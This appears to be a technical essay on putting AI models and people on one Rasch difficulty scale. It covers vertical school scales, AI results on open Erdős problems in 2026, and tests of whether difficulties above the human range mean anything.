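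One way to look for such errors is to run the chain in a loop. Gafni and Melamed, in *Using the Circular Equating Paradigm for Comparison of Linear Equating Models*, linked a test back to itself through a series of other tests, so any difference between the final and original scores was error. A loop with AI models could go from ordinary people to weak models, then to strong models, then to human experts through competition problems, and back to ordinary people through exam questions. If the shifts don't add up to about zero, at least one link is wrong. However, they can also add up to zero when links are wrong. For example, if the weak and strong models have the same one-logit advantage on every item they share with people, the loop adds that logit on the way to the models and subtracts it on the way back.

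### Vertical scales in schools

Schools use chains like this to measure growth. Third-graders and eighth-graders take different mathematics tests, but neighbouring grades can share some items. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a tutorial, traces the idea to a method the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1925 and shows how to extend ordinary linking across more than two grades. The resulting vertical scale gives eighth-grade items a difficulty in third-grade units, although no third-grader has tried them.

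*New evidence on learning trajectories in a low-income setting* states the assumption behind such scales, that children move up a fixed item curve as they learn. The study tests this by estimating item values from the 2003 answers alone, holding them fixed, and comparing the predictions with the same children's 2006 answers to the shared items. Researchers could test AI models the same way, by fixing item values from one generation and checking whether the next generation's answers follow the same curves.

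The assumption can fail even over a couple of years of school. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023) compared pupils in grades 3 and 4 with pupils in grades 5 and 6 on 25 items. At least two of three DIF measures flagged each item, and all three flagged 16 of them. The results therefore support separate item values for different grades. The flags don't show how large the differences are, but a vertical scale that required unflagged anchor items would have had none to use.

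A linked scale can cover a wider range if researchers drop some anchors, the shared items that link the tests. *Developmental Change in Associations Between Mental Health and Academic Ability Across Grades* built a scale for grades 1 to 12. It removed six items with irregular answers, kept 13 others with severe differential item functioning (DIF) but stopped using them as anchors, and compared four linking methods. A model with a single ability fit most grades acceptably but a few of the higher grades less well.

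Children in neighbouring grades differ from each other far less than people differ from AI models. A school scale also becomes easier to check over time, because third-graders eventually reach eighth grade and can take the items that the chain placed on the scale. Open problems don't allow the same check, because no later group of people can be expected to solve them.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

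The website that catalogues the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems listed 652 as open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned 65 of these into 68 conjectures, selected for difficulty and interest. Five AI models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

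Adamczewski and Bloom then had GPT-6 Astra try most of the conjectures again, some with larger budgets and different settings. If every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, the results imply the following difficulties under the Rasch model, in logits relative to Astra's ability.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Estimated difficulty | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | none finite | below −0.4 |
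| 126 | 4 of 4 | none finite | below 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | −2.6 to 2.6 |
| 548 and 571 | 1 of 3 each | 0.7 | −2.3 to 4.8 |
| Any problem with three failures | 0 of 3 | none finite | above −0.5 |

These ranges are so wide that a problem with three failures could be easier than problem 1. The failures are more informative as a group. Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the other conjectures. If all 56 were equally hard, their difficulty would be at least 4.0 logits above Astra's ability.

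The solved problems probably look easier than they are, because an item gets a finite difficulty only after at least one success. Suppose Astra has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each of three attempts. Among such problems that it solves at least once, the observed success rate averages 37%, which makes them look about 1.7 logits too easy.

The estimates also depend on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 in the original run, but the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted it as a failure in the $300 benchmark and as a success in the larger set. An AI model has a different ability at each budget, so anchors should use the same budget as the open problems.

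None of these values are in human units. Converting them requires Astra's position on the human scale, which in turn requires a chain of easier items that weaker models and people sometimes solve. The other four models can't help build that chain here because they solved none of the items. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a more useful case, a conjecture that two mathematicians published in 2019 and couldn't prove in several attempts. After GPT-5.4 Pro solved it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each solved it at least some of the time in tests. An item like this can link models from different developers if testers also record the models' failures.

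Most announced results leave out the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions from an internal model. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an Anthropic mathematician reported that the public Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten within 24 hours. That is good evidence that the two developers' models can solve some of the same problems. But a solved problem could have taken one attempt or a hundred, and the success rates those imply differ by more than 4 logits under the Rasch model.

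OpenAI's October release is better in this respect because it gives a total. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, of which 63% were full solutions. The success rate across all 4,000 was therefore about 6%. The problems certainly varied in difficulty, but if they had all been equally hard, each would be about 2.8 logits above the model's ability. A single attempt at each problem can't show which were harder. One failure is compatible with any difficulty down to 2.9 logits below the model's ability, and one success with any difficulty up to 2.9 logits above it.

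### What counts as a human attempt

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. People had worked on some of the same problems for decades. To put the AI and human records in one table, researchers have to decide what each row of human data represents.

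Suppose 80 mathematicians have spent a combined 1,000 months on a problem without solving it.

| What counts as one attempt | Failed attempts | Lowest plausible difficulty, relative to the ability of whoever made the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field's effort | 1 | −2.9 |
| One mathematician's total effort | 80 | 3.3 |
| One month of work | 1,000 | 5.8 |

The history is the same in each row, but the bound moves by almost 9 logits. Part of this shift is only a change of reference, because a whole field working for decades is much more able than one mathematician working for a month. Researchers would need to estimate each of those abilities separately, and school exams don't let them do that. The anchors in a typical link come from exams that allow a few minutes per question, so a predicted success rate of 0.8% for an average person would apply only to a few minutes' work, not to a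 year's.

The failures aren't independent either. Mathematicians read each other's papers and often try the same ideas, so 80 failures may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Some attempts also could never have succeeded. For problem 74, Erdős and his co-authors suspected that a certain kind of graph existed, and Astra proved that it doesn't. Someone who spent years trying to construct one would have failed at any level of ability. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a different set of open problems, estimates that 10% to 40% of them have no solution in the form required. If AI models repeatedly failed on those, the problems would look extremely difficult.

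Human effort is also very uneven. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and turned out to be easy. For the same set of non-Erdős open problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that the number of mathematicians who had made serious attempts ranged from 2–4 to 50–100 per problem, according to the people who contributed the problems. Two failures show only that a problem's difficulty is at most 1.2 logits below those mathematicians' ability, while 100 failures put it at least 3.5 logits above.

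The contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need to have a 50% chance of solving each problem. This is close to the definition of Rasch difficulty with time added, because the contributors were estimating how much time would raise that person's effective ability to the level of the problem. The guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors warned that these guesses might be no better than noise, so they are a weak basis for placing the problems on the scale.

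Astra and the mathematicians may not have attempted the same task. Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, while mathematicians who tried the same conjectures only had to convince other mathematicians. An earlier AI proof about distances between points in a plane took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to derive a deep known result from scratch. Attempts also vary widely in how much computing they use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for its earlier work on the Navier-Stokes problem, while the average October result needed a small fraction of that.

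A fairer comparison would give mathematicians who are new to a problem a fixed time and the same library as the AI model, and record every failure. Most attempts at famous problems would fail, so the study would also need somewhat easier research problems as anchors. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof that offers ten candidates, all questions that mathematicians had met in their own research and solved but not published. Four AI systems tried them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Each problem has a human solver, but that solver chose the question and had no time limit. Other mathematicians would have to try the problems under recorded conditions before anyone could estimate how hard they are for people.

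## Whether difficulty above the human range means anything

In the example with five anchors, an item that 200 people had tried and failed had an AI difficulty of 2.4, which the link converted to about 4.9 on the human scale. That 4.9 could mean that a person would need an ability of 4.9 to have an even chance of solving the item. It could describe only how hard the item is for AI models, expressed in human-scale units. Or it could be just a rank, which puts the item above one at 3 and below one at 6 but doesn't measure the distances between them.

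### What a value of 4.9 could mean

Reading a difficulty of 4.9 as a claim about people requires assuming that the item has the same curve for people as for AI models, and that human ability extends that far up the scale. If ability is normally distributed and the human sample represents the world's population, about one person in 1.8 million (roughly 4,500 people) has an ability of at least 4.9 and should solve the item at least half the time. The exam that supplied the anchors has too few hard questions to identify them. Above about 6.3, the expected number of such people falls below one, so a difficulty of 7 or 10 describes how a hypothetical person would do.

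Interpreting a difficulty of 4.9 as a claim about AI models requires sound anchors and an AI scale that holds from the anchors up to the item, but no assumption about how people would do on that item. The link can support this claim, within errors that grow with distance from the anchors. The claim may be enough for research on training with easier problems, since Kordi and colleagues found that transfer shrinks as the gap in AI-based difficulty grows. But researchers can't use it to work out how far a problem exceeds the ability of the people who would have to check the answers.

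A rank assumes the least. Hernández-Orallo cites an argument by the psychometrician Frederic Lord that any transformation of the ability scale that preserves order gives an equally valid model. For example, replace θ by $u = e^{\theta}$ and $b$ by $v = e^{b}$, and the Rasch model becomes

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{u}{u+v},$$

with the same predictions as before. Items at 0, 2 and 4.9 move to 1, 7.4 and 134. On the logit scale the upper gap is about 1.5 times the lower one, and on the new scale it is about 20 times. Logit gaps do have a meaning, because they are ratios of odds, but only where the Rasch model fits, and nobody can check the fit for people where all of them fail.

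Linking doesn't change how items rank in difficulty for AI models, because converting difficulties with a positive $A$ preserves their order. That ranking also holds for people only if people and models find the same items harder. Their difficulties agree moderately on existing tests, so the ranking is doubtful for two items close together and more plausible for items many logits apart.

### Why sound anchors aren't enough

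A test for differential item functioning (DIF) needs some successes and some failures in each group, so it can't properly test an item that no person solves. Suppose the AI answers fix an item's difficulty, and 200 people, all with θ = 0, fail it. The likelihood-ratio statistic $G^2$ for assuming the item has that same difficulty for people is 3.0 if the difficulty is 4.9, and 0.02 if it is 10. Both statistics are below the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the test rejects neither difficulty, and the higher one is further from rejection.

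Even perfectly invariant anchors don't determine the item's human difficulty. The hardest of the five anchors has a difficulty of 1.0 for people and −0.7 for AI models, and the unsolved item is 3.1 logits harder on the AI scale. The link assumes that each of those 3.1 logits equals 1.25 human logits, as it did among the anchors. The table shows what happens if this rate changes beyond the hardest anchor. Its final column assumes a discrimination of 1 for people.

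| Human logits per AI logit beyond the hardest anchor | Difficulty for people | Expected solvers among 100 people at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 25 |
| 1.25 | 4.9 | 13 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |

All three rows fit the anchors exactly. The 200 failures are evidence against a difficulty of 4.1, which would produce them only 4% of the time, but not against a difficulty of 7.2.

### Reasons to expect the pattern to continue

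The upper end of the human range depends on who took the test, and adding experts would extend it. A sudden change in the pattern among the anchors at exactly that point would be a coincidence, so it is reasonable to expect the pattern to continue a little way past it, especially if many anchors over a wide range fit it.

Human ratings and AI results also partly agree on which items are harder, which gives extrapolation some basis. *RIDE* found a moderate correlation between the two in competition mathematics, and it stayed about the same when IRT difficulties from 35 AI models replaced raw error rates. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to lie between the AI answers and the human ratings, not in how researchers summarise the answers.

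The best argument that difficulty above the human range means something would be a record of correct predictions for items that only a few of the ablest people solve, but no such record exists yet. If a link built without those people's responses correctly predicted how many of them would solve these items, extrapolating slightly beyond the human range would be easier to defend.

### Reasons to expect it to break

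The argument from coincidence leaves out how researchers pick these items. They choose problems that AI models solve and people don't, which selects for items that are unusually hard for people. Suppose many items have a linked difficulty of 3, but their real difficulty for people is equally often 1, 3 or 5. If 200 people at θ = 0 try each item, the chance that all 200 fail is 26% when the difficulty is 5, and less than 0.01% when it is 1 or 3. So nearly every item that no one solves has a human difficulty of 5, which is 2 logits above its linked difficulty, even though the link is right on average across all the items.

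Items above the human range may also require new skills. Unlike an exam question that takes minutes, a research problem may require someone to decide what to prove first and to abandon an approach after weeks. To look for such changes, one could use the 18 rubrics from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), called the ADeLe demand scales after the set of annotated questions built with them. Each rubric rates one demand of an item, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or modelling other minds, from 0 to 5+. A language model assigns the levels from the item's text, without using anyone's answers.

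A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item demands 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2. Researchers could rate the demands of the anchors and the unsolved items on scales like these. If the anchors reach level 3 in logical reasoning and the unsolved items are all at 5+, the anchors provide no evidence about reasoning at that level. But the rubrics can't rank the unsolved items, because they give everything from level 5 upwards the same label.

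Another worry is that the AI models' advantage grows with difficulty, though this is sometimes harmless. Suppose a person gets each step of a calculation right 90% of the time and an AI model 99% of the time, with independent errors. On a single step, the gap in log-odds is 2.4. On a problem with 100 steps, the person succeeds 0.003% of the time and the AI model 37%, so the gap is 10. Any person or AI model that gets 99.3% of steps right has an even chance of solving the whole problem. The curve relating step accuracy to success is the same for both groups, and the gap grows because that curve is much steeper for long problems.

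If the person has θ = 0 and the AI model has θ = 2.4, a Rasch link based on single steps gives the long problem a difficulty of 2.9, close to the correct 2.8. But it also predicts that the person will succeed 5% of the time, which is more than 1,000 times too high. A difficulty estimate can therefore be close to the ability a person would need and still give a very wrong prediction of how often ordinary people would succeed. If the AI model also keeps track of earlier steps better than an equally accurate person, the problem has DIF, and even the 2.9 is wrong.

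The models that can solve the hardest problems may also be the least like people. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which models weaker at math reproduced students' results on test items better than stronger models did, possibly because the stronger models made too few mistakes. If so, good agreement between people and weak models wouldn't justify a conversion based on the strongest models.

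Only a human success could show that an item's difficulty value is too high. A person with ability θ = 3 would solve an item of difficulty 10 less than once in 1,000 attempts. But once an AI model's solution is public, fewer people will try the problem without having seen the solution, and any human success will be hard to interpret.

### Checks that the scale could fail

A good check is to predict how the strongest people answer the hard items without using those answers to build the link. Researchers would estimate everyone's ability from easier items, set aside the hard-item answers of 100 people near θ = 3, and rebuild the link from the remaining people and the AI models. They would then predict how many of the 100 solve each hard item. For the item in the three-row table, a difficulty of 4.9 predicts 13 solvers, and the actual number would usually fall between about 7 and 20 by chance.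 The alternatives predict 25 and 1.5, so 100 people would usually be enough to distinguish them.

The predictions should cover all the hardest items and, separately, those that the remaining people all failed. If the errors are larger on the second set, the selection effect is real. The predictions should also beat those made from the weaker people's answers alone, since otherwise the AI models add nothing. Repeating the check with lower cut-offs would show how quickly the error grows with distance. Failing the check would be strong evidence against extending the scale beyond the best people in the study, though passing wouldn't prove that the scale holds there.

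Researchers could also estimate item difficulties without the strongest AI models, then predict which hard items those models solve. When all the weaker models fail an item, its difficulty has to be estimated from the answers of people who solve it. This reverses the original problem, since people supply the difficulties above the weaker models' range, and researchers can check the predictions against the strongest models' actual results. Kordi and colleagues ran a related test of their AI-based difficulties on models they had left out, but they didn't choose those models for their strength, and their difficulties used no human answers.

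No published study appears to have left out the strongest people or the strongest models when fitting a joint scale. *RankLLM* (2026) comes closer with a comparison between model families. It used 30 AI models to score the difficulty of 35,550 questions. Each model's failure adds to a question's difficulty, and it adds more if the model is strong and rarely fails. On one question, GPT-4o's failure contributed 33% of the difficulty, while the failure of a weaker model, Yi-1.5-34B, contributed 10%.

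The study then looked for questions on which a single family, such as Qwen or Llama, supplied more than 90% of the difficulty and at least two of its members failed. It found 246, or 0.7%, and none among the 1,000 hardest questions. This is some evidence that few questions are hard for one family alone. But it is weak evidence about the hardest questions, because when models from nearly every family fail, no family can supply 90% of the difficulty. The ranking of those 1,000 questions by difficulty could still differ between families. A stricter check would estimate difficulties separately from each family's answers and compare how the hard questions rank, allowing for noise.

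### Difficulty as the share of people who succeed

A different approach defines difficulty by how rare success is. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero and colleagues set an item's level to

$$L=-\log_B p,$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed and $B$ is a base. With $B$ = 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a million can solve is at level 6. The paper also uses a version that adds half a level throughout.

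Nobody has tested a random sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate $p$. Each prompt contained the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success rate. To test whether language models can adjust a success rate from one group to another, they gave the models the rate for one subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which they already knew. They tried five language models on questions from ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, and from PISA and TIMSS. For ICAR and TIMSS, they also reported how close the unadjusted subgroup rate was to the full-sample rate.

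| Test | Average error of the language models | Correlation with true rates | Average error without adjustment | Correlation without adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 6.8 points | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | 0.76 to 0.83 | not reported | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 12.9 points | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the language models' adjustments helped. On TIMSS, most of the models had larger errors than the unadjusted rates, and all of them ranked the questions less well, although the two sets of figures average over countries differently. The TIMSS countries fell into two clusters. The correlation was about 0.59 in the cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in the one that included Singapore, Korea, Egypt and Indonesia. That is a serious problem for estimates of how the whole world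 would do.

The validation also provides little evidence about very hard items. An error of 3 percentage points shifts an item that half of people solve by less than 0.03 levels at base 10. The same error shifts an item by 0.6 levels if it changes the solve rate from 1% to 4%. With an error that large, we can't distinguish an item that one person in a thousand solves from an item that one in a million solves.

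Romero and colleagues then compared the estimated shares with levels on the ADeLe scales, whose original rule of thumb was that each level is ten times rarer than the one below. For each kind of demand, they took the items on which that demand was the highest or tied for highest, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the base $B$, the factor by which each level is rarer than the one below, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in those averages that the line explains. The last column gives the level, $\log_B(8.3\times10^9)$, at which the expected number of solvers among the about 8.3 billion people alive drops below one.

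| Demand | Fitted base $B$ | $R^2$ | Level with fewer than one expected solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 31.95 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| Attention and scanning | 17.19 | 0.86 | 8.0 |
| *Original rule of thumb* | *10* | | *9.9* |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 0.64 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.77 | 14.1 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.17 | 0.98 | 19.8 |
| Atypicality (how unusual the task is) | 2.99 | 0.12 | 20.9 |
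| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.74 | 0.57 | 41 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.60 | 0.43 | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.67 | 99 |

Going up five levels makes success about 16 times rarer for quantitative and logical reasoning and 33 million times rarer for volume. The bases behind these figures are rough, since each comes from at most five averages, and the line for social reasoning slopes the wrong way. At base 10, the scale reaches the limit of the existing population just before level 10. The formula still works above that, but level 12 would require a population 100 times larger. Defining difficulty by the share of people who succeed therefore doesn't give meaning to values far above the human range.

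Rarity also isn't quite the same as difficulty. A simple question in a language with 1,000 speakers would be at about level 6.9, even though all of them could answer it. An AI model trained on that language might also answer it easily.

The approach could still detect a bad link at moderate levels. Under the Rasch model, if human ability is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the share of people who solve a hard item is about $e^{0.5-b}$. For $b$ = 4.9 that is 1.2%, or level 1.9 at base 10, and each further level adds 2.3 logits. This share is much larger than the one in 1.8 million people whose ability reaches the item's difficulty, because people of lower ability sometimes succeed. If good evidence showed that the item was at level 6, the link, the Rasch curve or the normal distribution would have to be wrong.

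The best evidence would be counts of successes in very large competitions, rather than guesses by language models. With 300,000 entrants, researchers could observe a success rate of around one in 100,000. They would have to adjust for entrants being more able, on average, than the world's population.

### Difficulty as the search for a hidden rule

Hernández-Orallo's sequence test defines difficulty without a population of test-takers, as the amount of search needed to find a description that produces the right continuation. The idea comes from Leonid Levin, who showed that a systematic search takes a time of about $2^{\ell}\tau$ to find a program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $\tau$ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that time is $\ell+\log_2\tau$.

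In this test, the "program" is a prompt, and the computer that runs it is a small language model, the reference model. If $x$ is the visible part of the sequence, difficulty is

$$Kt=\min_p\,\bigl[-\log_2 P(p\mid x)+\log_2\tau(p)\bigr],$$

where $p$ ranges over prompts that make the reference model continue the sequence correctly. $P(p\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the prompt after seeing $x$, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of tokens it then uses. Each extra bit doubles the search.

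One sequence alternates between Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The visible part shows only four tastes, and without a hint the reference model went back to "sweet" instead of going on to "umami". The hint "5 basic tastes" corrected the error. The hint adds 31.6 bits to the item's difficulty and the 1,184 tokens the model used add 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. Twelve AI models made three attempts each, and 14 of the 36 attempts were correct. A common mistake was the same return to "sweet".

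The reference model doesn't need to be strong, since it only has to follow a hint. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 sequences passed every check, including a search for simpler rules that would continue the sequence differently. Across these sequences, the rank correlation between difficulty and success is −0.79 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67).

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
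|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Success rates keep falling as difficulty rises to the top of the scale, even for models much stronger than the one used to set it. But evidence about the hardest items is limited. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten hardest items on most of its attempts, a rate of 20% with a 95% interval of 3% to 56%.

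The measure is also an upper limit, because a longer search might find a smaller hint. Two of the ten hardest items look overestimated for this reason, and the six strongest models solved them on 61% and 78% of attempts. Using two other reference models, which accepted fewer items, gave correlations of −0.53 and −0.72. Even the number of characters in the rule, as first written, had a correlation of −0.68 on the 51 items. Much of the −0.79 correlation may therefore arise because long rules are hard to guess.

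Some short rules, such as one that scrambles a counter with a cipher, are almost impossible to guess. These would get a low difficulty although nobody could solve them. They don't appear in the test because the reference model can't run a cipher, but a better reference model might be able to. The test also covers only sequences, mostly built on English-language culture, and no people have taken it.

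Giving it to people would be an unusually good check on a linked scale. Researchers could use the easier sequences as anchors and measure how human difficulty rises with the number of bits. Suppose it rises by one logit for every 25 bits, and a 100-bit sequence has a difficulty of 2. A 200-bit sequence that only AI models solve should then have a linked difficulty of about 6. If most such sequences had linked difficulties of 3 or 12 instead, either the link or the search measure would have failed above the human range, and researchers would have to find out which. If their difficulties were close to 6, the case for treating them as difficulties for people would be much stronger, at least for sequences.

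Researchers can't apply the method to an open mathematics problem, but once an AI model has found a proof, they could look for the shortest hint that lets a weaker model find one too. The length of that hint would give an upper limit on the problem's difficulty in bits, which they could compare with its difficulty on the linked scale.
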